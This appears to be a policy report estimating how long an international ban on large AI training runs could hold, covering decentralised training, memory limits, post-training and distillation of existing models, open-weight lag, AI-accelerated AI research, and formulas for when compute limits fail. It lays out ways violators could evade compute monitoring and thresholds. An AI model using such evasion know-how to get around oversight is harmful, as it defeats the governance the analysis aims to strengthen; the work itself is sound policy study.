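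Later versions remove more of the waiting. Sites can send part of the model at a time while they continue training, and the latest version doesn't stop when one site is slow or breaks down. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) matched the quality of standard training on models with up to 9 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the required bandwidth from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second.

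Spreading a training run over many sites still wastes some computation, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that using eight sites instead of one is like losing a third of the training compute. If the same pattern continued to 10,000 sites, training would take about six times as much computation as in a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

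Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute than pretraining. Most of the work is running the model to generate attempts at a task, which machines can do separately using slightly outdated copies of the model. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The MIRI draft's lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models would therefore be especially vulnerable to violation through distributed training.

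### The largest public runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest known public distributed training run by late 2026, which trained a language model of the same name over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, but each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which ruled out home computers. A blockchain system rewarded useful contributions. At least 70 participants contributed, no more than 20 at a time.

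The participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed their changes more than 146-fold. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a much smaller model, the figure was 82%.

A standard formula gives the approximate training compute:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

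| Run or limit | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| MIRI's training cap | – | – | 10^24 FLOP |
| Grok 4 (one company's data centres) | – | – | About 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

Decentralised training is far behind the frontier. Covenant-72B, a model trained this way, performs roughly as well as Meta's 2023 model Llama 2. Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have taken about two thousand times as much.

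MIRI's cap is much closer, at only about twice the computation used to train Covenant-72B. The MIRI draft would have required approval for that run because it exceeded 10^22 FLOP. It would also have counted the participants as one cluster, since they worked jointly on a task over a network. The draft therefore already covers decentralised training, but inspectors would have to discover that separate sites were working together.

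### How far decentralised runs could grow

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the computation used in the largest decentralised training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the computation used in frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade. It thinks developers could combine existing methods to train much larger models over the internet, so bandwidth is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The harder problem is gathering enough chips. For a sense of scale, Epoch AI looks at two large networks of independent participants. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak, which would amount to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network uses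 about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. If training runs also became longer, these networks could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much computation as before. Growth at the recent rate could then last another three to six years.

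Growth in 2026 seems to have been slower than 20-fold a year. At that rate, the record should have risen about ninefold between March, when Covenant-72B appeared, and December, but no larger public run is known. The starting point may also have been lower than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated that the largest active network, which trained Covenant-72B, ran at about 1/300 of the speed of a leading data centre. The training rounds that Lidin and colleagues describe imply an average of about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is less than 1/4,000 of the data centre's speed.

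A ban would make it even harder for open projects to grow. Folding@home and Bitcoin grew because anyone could hear about them and join, whereas an illegal training network could not advertise for participants without alerting the authorities. A government or company that already had hidden chips wouldn't need volunteers, so Epoch AI's forecast is a poor guide to what such a violator could do. That would depend more on how many chips inspectors had missed.

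### Limits on memory and other remedies

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), an analysis from MIRI, concludes that a cluster limit based on speed alone would not be enough to prevent prohibited training. It recommends adding a memory limit, along with chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting, which could reveal unexplained spending on hardware.

A memory limit works because each site in DiLoCo has to hold a complete copy of the model, however many other sites take part. With the common training method that needs 16 bytes per parameter:

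largest model a site can train = memory ÷ 16 bytes

Suppose an unregistered cluster could have at most 320 GB of memory, enough to train a model with 20 billion parameters. Training it on the usual 20 tokens per parameter would take 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about a twentieth of MIRI's cap. Adding sites would let the violator train the same model on more text, but each increase in text would improve the model less. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of the memory, so halving the memory limit would cut the compute to a quarter.

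Developers could get around the memory limit. They may find training methods that use less memory, and Epoch AI describes experiments in which each site holds only part of the model, though the sites then have to exchange data at every step. A low limit would also affect harmless owners. A desktop computer with 512 GB of memory would exceed the limit in the example even if it had only a few per cent of an H100's speed.

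If a memory limit proved insufficient, Barnett suggests lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, though this would require more intrusive inspections. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but a competent violator might be able to evade this. Intelligence agencies could also search directly for distributed training operations.

Registries that record who owns each AI chip would help inspectors, who may notice that chips are missing even if they can't recognise a small site from outside. Spreading a run over many sites wastes some computation, so the run needs more chips. Epoch AI estimates that eight sites need about one and a half times as many chips as a single site to train an equally good model in the same time.

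More sites also usually mean more people who know about the project. Suppose a secret project involved 70 people, the number of known participants in Covenant-72B, and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.98^70, or about 76%. Laws that protect whistleblowers from dismissal and prosecution could raise each person's chance of reporting, but they would help less against a government that chose loyal staff and could punish their families.

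### Compared with better algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the computation that a dangerous system needs, while decentralised training increases the computation that a violator can use unnoticed. If a violator's usable computation suddenly increases, the ban fails earlier by this many years:

years lost = ln(increase in usable computation) ÷ ln(yearly factor of algorithmic progress)

The table applies this to a violator who expands from one hidden site to 10 or 100 of the same size. It uses Epoch AI's rough estimate of the computation lost when copies of the model diverge. The last two columns use the central estimate of today's rate of algorithmic progress and the slower rate that is a reasonable guess under a well-enforced ban.

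| Hidden sites | Increase in useful computation | Years lost if algorithms improve 2- to 3-fold a year | Years lost if they improve 1.2- to 1.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 times | 1.7 to 2.7 | 3.5 to 10 |
| 100 | 41 times | 3.4 to 5.4 | 7 to 20 |

At today's rate of progress, better algorithms are a bigger problem than decentralised training. Over ten years they would cut the computation needed by a factor of 1,000 to 59,000, far more than a violator could gain from using 100 sites. They also make lawful runs below the cap more dangerous. Decentralised training helps only violators, who must keep finding more chips and sites to keep gaining from it.

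If restrictions on research succeed, better algorithms would reduce the computation needed by a factor of only about 6 to 200 in ten years, and a violator with 100 sites could gain a similar advantage at once. A planner who expects slow algorithmic progress therefore has more reason to worry about decentralised training, and should subtract several years from the ban's expected life unless chip tracking can rule out large numbers of hidden sites.

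Barnett classifies the spread of distributed training methods as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. The MIRI draft would restrict further research on both, but the papers on DiLoCo are already public. Governments can still respond by tightening the limits on memory and tracking more chips. Better algorithms make that response less effective over time, because a violator who needs a third as much computation needs roughly a third as many sites. That leaves fewer missing chips to trace and fewer people who might report the project.

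## Allowing for models that already exist

A training cap restricts new models, but the ones trained before the ban remain. Their owners can train them further, let them reason for longer, give them better software, or use them to train smaller models. Each of these usually takes far less computation than training the original model, so a violator who starts from an existing model can do more with hidden chips than one who starts from scratch.

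### Further training

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, less than two months after GLM-5.2. Both versions use the same 753-billion-parameter base model, and according to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), all of the gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (command-line tasks) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
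| ExploitGym (attacks on software, 869 tasks, two hours each) | 29 solved | 105 solved |
| PostTrainBench (training other models) | 31.7 | 39.8 |

The last row matters for a ban because it shows further training making a model better at one part of AI research.

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article, argues that GLM-5.3 did not improve mainly by imitating stronger models. Z.ai used reinforcement learning with more computation and more varied practice tasks, and a developer can't get those tasks, or the systems for running them, by copying another model's answers. If imitation had been the main cause, others could not repeat the gain once stronger models stopped appearing.

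Other developers have made smaller gains. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, scored about 4 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index than the May version of DeepSeek-R1, and its estimated training compute was only about 5% higher. For comparison, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is 8 points. The margins of error for the two DeepSeek models overlap, so the true gain could be smaller.

### Longer reasoning and better software

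Z.ai also tested models with six hours for each ExploitGym task instead of two. GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks instead of 105, Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) solved 70 instead of 36, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293 instead of 216, which are increases of between 24% and 94%. But GLM-5.2 solved only 39 tasks in six hours, far fewer than GLM-5.3 solved in two, so on this test extra time did not make up for less training.

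A model can also use more computation by trying the same task repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and a reliable check can pick out the correct answer, then:

chance of success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds half the time has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time has a 65% chance in ten. Repeated attempts work well for computer programs and mathematical proofs, which a machine can check, but help much less with a research plan that takes months to test.

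Agent software, which lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, can improve without any change to the model, and so can the information the software supplies. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article by an Italian technology company, describes a test in which GPT-4.1 had to trigger known software bugs. With the same agent software, the model succeeded 3.45% of the time when given the least information about the bug and 17.12% when given the most. Early evidence on other tasks suggests that written instructions for a workflow raise agents' success rates by about 16 percentage points.

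This kind of improvement would be very hard to stop with a ban. Agent software may be a few hundred lines of code, and a set of instructions is just a text file. The MIRI draft doesn't count prompting, or any other method that leaves a model's weights unchanged, among the methods used to create frontier models.

### Distillation into smaller models

Distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist, because the smaller model is trained on a larger one's answers. This weakens a ban by reducing the hardware needed to use those abilities. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026 with 35 billion parameters, scores the same on Epoch AI's index as Claude Opus 4.1, which was Anthropic's largest flagship model six months earlier. At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen's weights take 17.5 GB, which fits on a gaming card. Distillation may explain only part of Qwen's score, since better data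 and training methods also make small models stronger.

Training a small model can take little computation. Qwen 3.5 Flash uses only 3 billion of its parameters to process each token. The MIRI draft allows training with up to 10^22 FLOP without approval, which is enough to train a model of this design on about 560 billion tokens of a larger model's output. Generating that much text would take a lot of computation, but this would count as inference rather than training.

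Above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors could refuse to approve distillation, because the draft lets them check how developers generate training data, but they would need new ways to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own reports of training compute. None had an independent technical way to verify that developers weren't using distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

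### MIRI's limit on further training

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Many have open weights, so governments can't stop people from using them but might still stop people from making large changes to them. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on any further training of a model that existed before the agreement, so a developer can't avoid the limit by describing the work as more pretraining. Regulators would also have to add together successive runs on the same model, or developers could stay under the limit by dividing a large run into several small ones.

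The limit is about 3% of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 and about 0.01% of the computation estimated for GPT-6 Astra. It still allows substantial changes to a smaller model. For example, developers could train a model with 72 billion parameters on another 230 billion tokens, about a fifth as much text as was used for Covenant-72B. Z.ai's documentation gives no figure for the computation behind GLM-5.3's gains, so it is unclear whether the limit would have prevented them.

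Outside registered data centres, this limit is easier to break than the main cap. A cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 73 days to reach 10^23. Memory gives some extra protection. The common training method needs 16 bytes per parameter, so 16 H100s, with 1,280 GB in total, can train a model of 80 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 would need about 12,000 GB, or at least 151 H100s. However, developers can leave most of a model's weights fixed and train a small set of added ones, which takes far less memory.

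### Why governments can't recall a model

The 16 H100s that could not fully retrain GLM-5.3 could easily run it. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights take up 753 GB, which leaves more than 500 GB of the GPUs' memory for working data. People who accept slower output can use much less memory. According to noze, the program colibri runs GLM-5.2 in about 25 GB of memory by reading most of the model from disk as needed.

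Barnett's *The Closing Window* argues for early action because training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while only a few are needed to run the finished model. Governments can find and monitor the large data centres used for training, but restricting the use of a finished model would mean monitoring small clusters everywhere. The developer also keeps its training chips, so a company with 100,000 chips could run more than 6,000 copies of a model that needs 16 chips per copy.

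Deleting the model would not solve the problem because, according to Barnett, no one yet knows how to verify deletion. Ordinary training puts many copies of the weights on different chips and saves intermediate versions. Even if developers kept tamper-proof logs, someone might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, such as its power use, and this would be easier for the developer than for an outside thief. The largest open models each have about a terabyte of weights, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours.

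Barnett's category of "catastrophically dangerous" models includes models that could directly cause a catastrophe, models that could greatly help to develop such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either of these things. So a model may be harmless at release and still belong in the category if 10^23 FLOP of further training would make it dangerous. Nobody can reliably test for that in advance, because nobody knows what later training methods will add.

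### How capable open-weight models were in late 2026

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best closed model had reached the same score on an index of general ability 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the average lag in the first months of 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete, when closed models could handle tasks that take people 8 to 12 hours.

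Other tests show a longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models for public tests, so the private results are probably a better guide to performance on real work.

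These figures compare public releases. Interconnects notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often spend months testing a model before releasing it, while Z.ai probably takes days. The best private models are therefore further ahead of open-weight models than these figures show. Open-weight models were probably 3 to 10 months behind the best public models, and several months further behind the best private ones.

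A lag of this length gives a ban little protection. Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Anyone who downloaded the model before a ban would keep that ability. Further training could also narrow the gap after the ban began, given how much GLM-5.3 improved in under two months.

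### AI systems that do AI research

The most important ability to keep out of open-weight models is AI research, because a model with that ability could find ways around the cap. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI's work on AI research is having a large effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the main findings. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Since October 2025, AI capabilities have advanced about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half (the interval is roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck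 that would prevent more. If AI accounts for over half of a doubling in speed, it makes progress at least 1.5 times as fast, compared with the earlier estimate of only 1.15 to 1.2 times in *My picture of the present in AI*.

METR acknowledges that the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations. But Anthropic's own position is close to METR's. Its safety policy sets a threshold of "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic meets if progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

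In a separate review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a Claude model from September on Raschka's index. That index doesn't measure research ability, and Anthropic's private models in July may have been stronger than its public ones. Even so, open-weight models with similar research abilities could be months away, if they don't exist already.

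Doubling the pace of AI research is still far from automating it, since people continue to do much of the work. But Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, wants the halt to come before any system can automate AI research, and by late 2026 little time seemed to remain. A ban that starts after such a system exists would have to control inference as well as training. Barnett thinks control could be effectively impossible if the weights had leaked or the developer had published them. Restrictions on human researchers would also achieve much less, because the system could do the research in their place.

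### Whether gains from existing models level off

If a ban starts in time, the improvement of existing models may slow down by itself. Distillation can't keep raising the highest level of ability without stronger models to learn from. Longer reasoning takes more and more compute for each additional success, and developers will probably make the easiest improvements to instructions and agent software first. Some agent software, such as systems that coordinate large teams of agents, may not work well until the models themselves get better.

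Further training is the main reason for doubt. There is no sign in GLM-5.3 that its base model has reached a ceiling, and we can't tell from one upgrade where that ceiling is. If more post-training alone could turn existing base models into automated AI researchers, as Larsen and colleagues suggest, the ban's margin depends on the limit for further training rather than the main cap. If the necessary post-training takes 10^25 FLOP, a limit of 10^23 would leave a hundredfold margin, which better reinforcement learning methods would reduce every year.

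For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that longer reasoning, distillation and better software will reduce the ban's margin once, by about one order of magnitude, mostly within the first few years. This is a guess, based mainly on Epoch AI's estimate that the first reasoning models made a tenfold gain on some tests. The models of late 2026 already have some of that gain, so the remaining loss could be smaller. This allowance excludes gains from further training because they could continue for as long as violators have chips and researchers find better methods.

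## Projecting when the limit stops working

A planner can combine the computation a dangerous system needs, the pace of algorithmic progress and the amount of hidden hardware in one formula:

T = ln(R ÷ U) ÷ ln(a)

- T is the number of years from the start of the ban until the limit stops working.
- R is the training compute, in FLOP, that a dangerous system needs with the algorithms available when the ban starts.
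- U is the largest training run, in FLOP, that someone could carry out on unmonitored compute.
- a is the factor by which better algorithms cut the computation needed each year.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

After T years the system needs R ÷ a^T, and the limit stops working when that falls to U. If R is 10^28 and U is 10^24, algorithms have to become 10,000 times as efficient. If their efficiency triples each year, the limit stops working after about 8.4 years.

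The result is an illustration rather than a forecast, because nobody knows R, and a will probably change during a ban. Barnett warns that it may be impossible to know when governments will pass the "point of no return". The formula is more useful for comparing policies.

### Results for different inputs

The table uses two values of U. The first is 10^24 FLOP, which sixteen H100-equivalents, the MIRI draft's cluster limit, can perform in two years. MIRI notes that a run of that length would be unprecedented and that the authorities might detect it. The second is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which one H100-equivalent can perform in a year, and it represents a much stricter regime. For R, the range of 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP is a guess at the compute needed to automate AI research, and 10^30 FLOP covers the possibility that this guess is far too low.

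| R (FLOP) | U (FLOP) | a = 1.1 | a = 1.5 | a = 3 | a = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10^24 | 48 years | 11 years | 4 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^26 | 3 × 10^22 | 85 | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| 10^28 | 10^24 | 97 | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| 10^28 | 3 × 10^22 | 133 | 31 | 12 | 4 |
| 10^30 | 10^24 | 145 | 34 | 13 | 5 |
| 10^30 | 3 × 10^22 | 182 | 43 | 16 | 6 |

The middle two columns deserve the most weight. Threefold is the rate the MIRI draft assumes for today's progress and the lowest Barnett cites, so unrestricted research could use up the margin sooner than that column shows. A gain of 1.5 is within the range of 1.2 to 1.7 that seems plausible under a well-enforced ban, while a gain of 1.1 would require a more complete halt to research. The last column is close to Scher's forecast for catch-up progress, so it applies better to abilities that some model already has than to superintelligence.

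These are the dates when a violator could start training. Someone who began a two-year run at year 23 would finish at year 25, unless the cluster was found first. But longer reasoning, distillation and better software may let a violator use only a tenth of the training compute. That would bring the dates forward by 5.7 years for a yearly gain of 1.5 times, and by 2.1 years for a yearly gain of 3 times.

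The rows with U at 10^24 FLOP also apply to registered data centres, because that is MIRI's training cap. If regulators never lowered the cap, a developer could lawfully train the dangerous system from the date in each row, provided inspectors approved the methods.

If R is smaller than U, the formula gives a negative answer, which means the limit never worked. One commenter told MIRI that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, which would make R smaller than U.

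### How fast the cluster limit has to shrink

Governments can respond by lowering the cluster limit. Scher and colleagues point out that if the computation needed falls threefold each year, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor has to fall threefold as well. Otherwise inspectors become less and less sure of what people could build unseen. Starting from MIRI's limit:

cluster limit after t years = 16 ÷ a^t H100-equivalents

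At a threefold yearly gain, the limit is 5.3 H100-equivalents after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three.

| The limit falls below the speed of | a = 1.1 | a = 1.5 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 29 years | 7 years | 2.5 years |
| One RTX 5090 gaming card | 45 | 11 | 4 |
| The AI processor in a basic Copilot+ laptop | 70 | 16 | 6 |

The table holds consumer hardware at its 2025 level. If gaming cards at a given price became 49% faster each year, as data-centre chips have, then at a gain of 1.5 the falling limit would reach the top card after about 5 years instead of 11.

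This schedule keeps the original safety margin. Governments could instead keep the limit at 16 H100s and let the margin shrink. If R is 10^28 FLOP and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they could wait 8.4 years before the first cut, and the limit would not have to fall below one H100 until almost year 11. But waiting safely requires knowing R. If R were 10^26 FLOP, a government following that plan would make its first cut about four years too late.

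Barnett writes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if, for example, a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. An RTX 5090 could perform about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in two years. If R is 10^28, one card would be enough after 12 years at the slowest rate Barnett cites (threefold a year) and after a little over 3 years at the fastest (sixtyfold a year).

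Inspectors would probably have trouble well before that. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, identifies finding hidden hardware as the task most likely to fail as the threshold falls. It assesses enforcement at several fixed thresholds. It leaves for later research whether there is a facility size below which no detection method works, and how much a ban on research could slow the threshold's fall. If the smallest detectable cluster were 4 H100-equivalents, for example, the threshold would reach it in 1.3 years with a threefold annual gain, or 3.4 years with a 1.5-fold gain.

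### Adding growth in unmonitored compute

The basic formula holds U constant, which is correct for someone who stays within the cluster limit. A violator who hides a larger cluster on a fixed budget can buy more speed each year. If h is the yearly growth factor of unmonitored compute, then:

T = ln(R ÷ U) ÷ (ln a + ln h)

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses annual improvement rates of 1.3 times for hardware and 3 times for algorithms. Together, these cut the cost of training a model to a given capability by a factor of 3.9 each year. The paper concludes that monitoring has to cover more compute over time or cover a large amount from the start.

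For a treaty scenario, Rahman assumes hardware improves by 6% a year and software by 50%. The table compares these rates with alternatives, starting from U = 10^24 FLOP.

| Scenario | a | h | T if R = 10^26 | T if R = 10^28 | T if R = 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions on research or hardware | 3 | 1.3 | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| Slower research, hardware at Epoch AI's current trend | 1.5 | 1.49 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
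| Treaty scenario | 1.5 | 1.06 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Slower research, hidden chips wear out by 10% a year | 1.5 | 0.9 | 15 | 31 | 46 |

Once a ban has slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5 times a year, hardware improving at 1.49 times a year weakens the limit almost as quickly as algorithms do. Letting chips improve freely would then roughly halve how long the limit works. Without restrictions on research, stopping hardware progress would add less than two years to the 7-year figure.

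The last row assumes that violators can't replace chips that fail. If algorithms also improve by only 10% a year, hidden hardware loses speed slightly faster than algorithms improve, so the formula gives no date when the limit fails.

### Which input matters most

In the next table, one input changes at a time. The starting values are R = 10^27 FLOP, U = 10^24 FLOP, a = 1.5 and no growth in unmonitored compute. With these values, the limit stops working after 17 years.

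| Input | Unfavourable value | T | Favourable value | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (a) | 3 | 6 years | 1.2 | 38 years |
| Unmonitored run (U) | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 26 |
| Growth of unmonitored compute (h) | 1.49 | 9 | 0.9 | 23 |
| Compute needed (R) | 10^26 FLOP | 11 | 10^28 FLOP | 23 |

Algorithmic progress makes the largest difference overall, but hidden hardware produces the worst single result. The unfavourable value of U is the amount of computation that 4,000 hidden H100-equivalents, about one in 10,000 of the world's stock, could perform in two years. If R is only 10^26 FLOP, a cluster that size makes the limit ineffective from the day it starts.

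The ranges are judgements, so the ranking depends partly on their widths. The formula itself is firmer evidence. R and U affect T only through their logarithms, so a tenfold error in either changes T by the same number of years: 2.1 when the yearly gain is threefold, 5.7 when it is 1.5-fold and 24 when it is 1.1-fold. Uncertainty about R therefore matters little if algorithms are improving quickly, and a great deal if a ban has nearly stopped their improvement.

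With R at 10^28, U at 10^24 and a threefold yearly gain, the limit holds for 8.4 years. A government could double that by restricting research enough to slow the yearly gain to about 1.7-fold. To get the same result by tightening the hardware limit, it would have to cut the largest unmonitored run 10,000-fold, to 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in little more than a day. Restricting research is much more practical, if it works.

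Delaying the ban also shortens the time it can hold, because algorithms improve at full speed until it starts. If they improve threefold a year without a ban and 1.5-fold a year under one, each year of delay uses up as much of the margin as 2.7 years under the ban.

The formula's least realistic assumption is that a is constant. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms are now becoming about 3.5 times as efficient each year, but in their model the percentage gain shrinks steadily once experimental compute stops growing. Suppose efficiency is tripling each year when experimental compute stops growing, and the limit stops working once efficiency has improved 100-fold. The 100-fold improvement would take 4.2 years at a constant rate, but in their model it would take 16 years if both parameters, λ and β, are 0.5, and 90 years if both are 1.

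The model assumes that AI systems do not speed up research on a fixed number of chips. If they did, the yearly gain a would rise during the ban. For example, if R were 10^28, U were 10^24, and a rose from 1.5 to 10 after the tenth year, the limit would stop working after 12 years instead of 23.

### What a single sudden gain does

If one invention makes training J times as efficient, the limit fails earlier by ln(J) ÷ ln(a) years. Two estimates of the transformer's effect give an idea of how large J could be. One is 7.2, which Scher and colleagues use in arguing for research restrictions, and the other is 352, from the extrapolation to 2023's scale. The table uses R = 10^28 FLOP and U = 10^24 FLOP.

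| Sudden gain | a = 1.1 | a = 1.5 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 years | 23 years | 8 years |
| 7.2-fold | 76 | 18 | 7 |
| 352-fold | 35 | 8 | 3 |

The smaller jump shortens T by 21% and the larger by 64%, whatever the rate of progress. A jump therefore removes more years from a ban that has slowed routine research, because each factor of ten in the margin would have lasted longer.

The figures are for a jump that comes early. At a yearly gain of 1.5, a 352-fold jump any time after year 8 would make the limit useless on the day of the discovery. With R at 10^26 FLOP, the same jump would make the limit useless even on its first day, because the whole margin is only 100-fold.

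### Published statements on duration

Several authors have said how long a halt or slowdown should last, or how much time it could buy. Rearranging the formula gives the fastest algorithmic progress that each duration can tolerate:

a = (R ÷ U)^(1 ÷ T)

Scher and colleagues want a halt that can last for decades. They think a shorter pause of, say, five years might reduce risk substantially but might not be enough. They admit that keeping the agreement in force for as long as necessary may not be practical. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for dealing with the risk of extinction from AI, aims to prevent superintelligence for the next 20 years if governments carry out its first phase correctly.

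The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about AI, recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, describes spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. In the online discussion of the plan, a commenter who preferred heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power guessed that these alone would often delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years, with algorithms still improving but much more slowly.

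| Duration | Fastest tolerable a if R = 10^26 | Fastest tolerable a if R = 10^28 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (the shorter pause that Scher and colleagues consider) | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 10 years (AI Futures Project) | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 15 to 30 years (heavy restrictions on compute supply) | 1.4 to 1.2 | 1.8 to 1.4 |
| 20 years (*A Narrow Path*) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 30 years (one reading of "decades") | 1.2 | 1.4 |

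These figures again assume that U is 10^24 FLOP and that hidden hardware does not grow. If R is 10^28 FLOP, a limit could last ten years if progress slowed only modestly from threefold a year. Lasting twenty or thirty years would require a research restriction that kept yearly progress within the plausible range of 1.2 to 1.7 times. If R is 10^26 FLOP, lasting thirty years would require progress at or slightly below the bottom of that range. The threefold rate in the MIRI draft is far too fast for a halt that long, because even a 20-year limit would require R to be above 10^33 FLOP. This is why Scher and colleagues treat the research restriction as essential.

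In one scenario from the AI Futures Project's discussion, governments have dismantled the chip supply chain, and a covert group makes one or two orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress between 2030 and 2040. That is a gain of 26% to 58% a year, a range that includes Rahman's 50%. At those rates, a margin of four orders of magnitude would last 20 to 40 years, and a margin of two orders would last 10 to 20.

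The plan that the group recommends depends less on scarce hardware. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the plan would pause software progress from about 2030 while total compute grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, an average of 2.5-fold a year. If hidden compute grew at the same rate, it would use up a margin of four orders of magnitude in ten years, even with no algorithmic progress. The ten-year delay therefore requires inspectors to keep track of nearly all the new chips.

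A pause can also become politically unsustainable before its technical margin runs out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival countries, one six months behind the other, that stop advancing AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with its paused rival. After two years of growth in compute, it would need only 5.7 months. The rival would then have less time to respond, so deterring a secret advance would take more monitoring. Once the time available to respond falls below about 6.9 months, the burden of the necessary monitoring outweighs what at least one country gains from cooperating.

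In Gan's main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. It stays worthwhile for 25.5 months if both countries also commit to verified safety research, and for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is never worthwhile. The AI Futures Project's plan includes a full pause of five years, from 2035 to 2040, which is nearly twice the longest of these periods.

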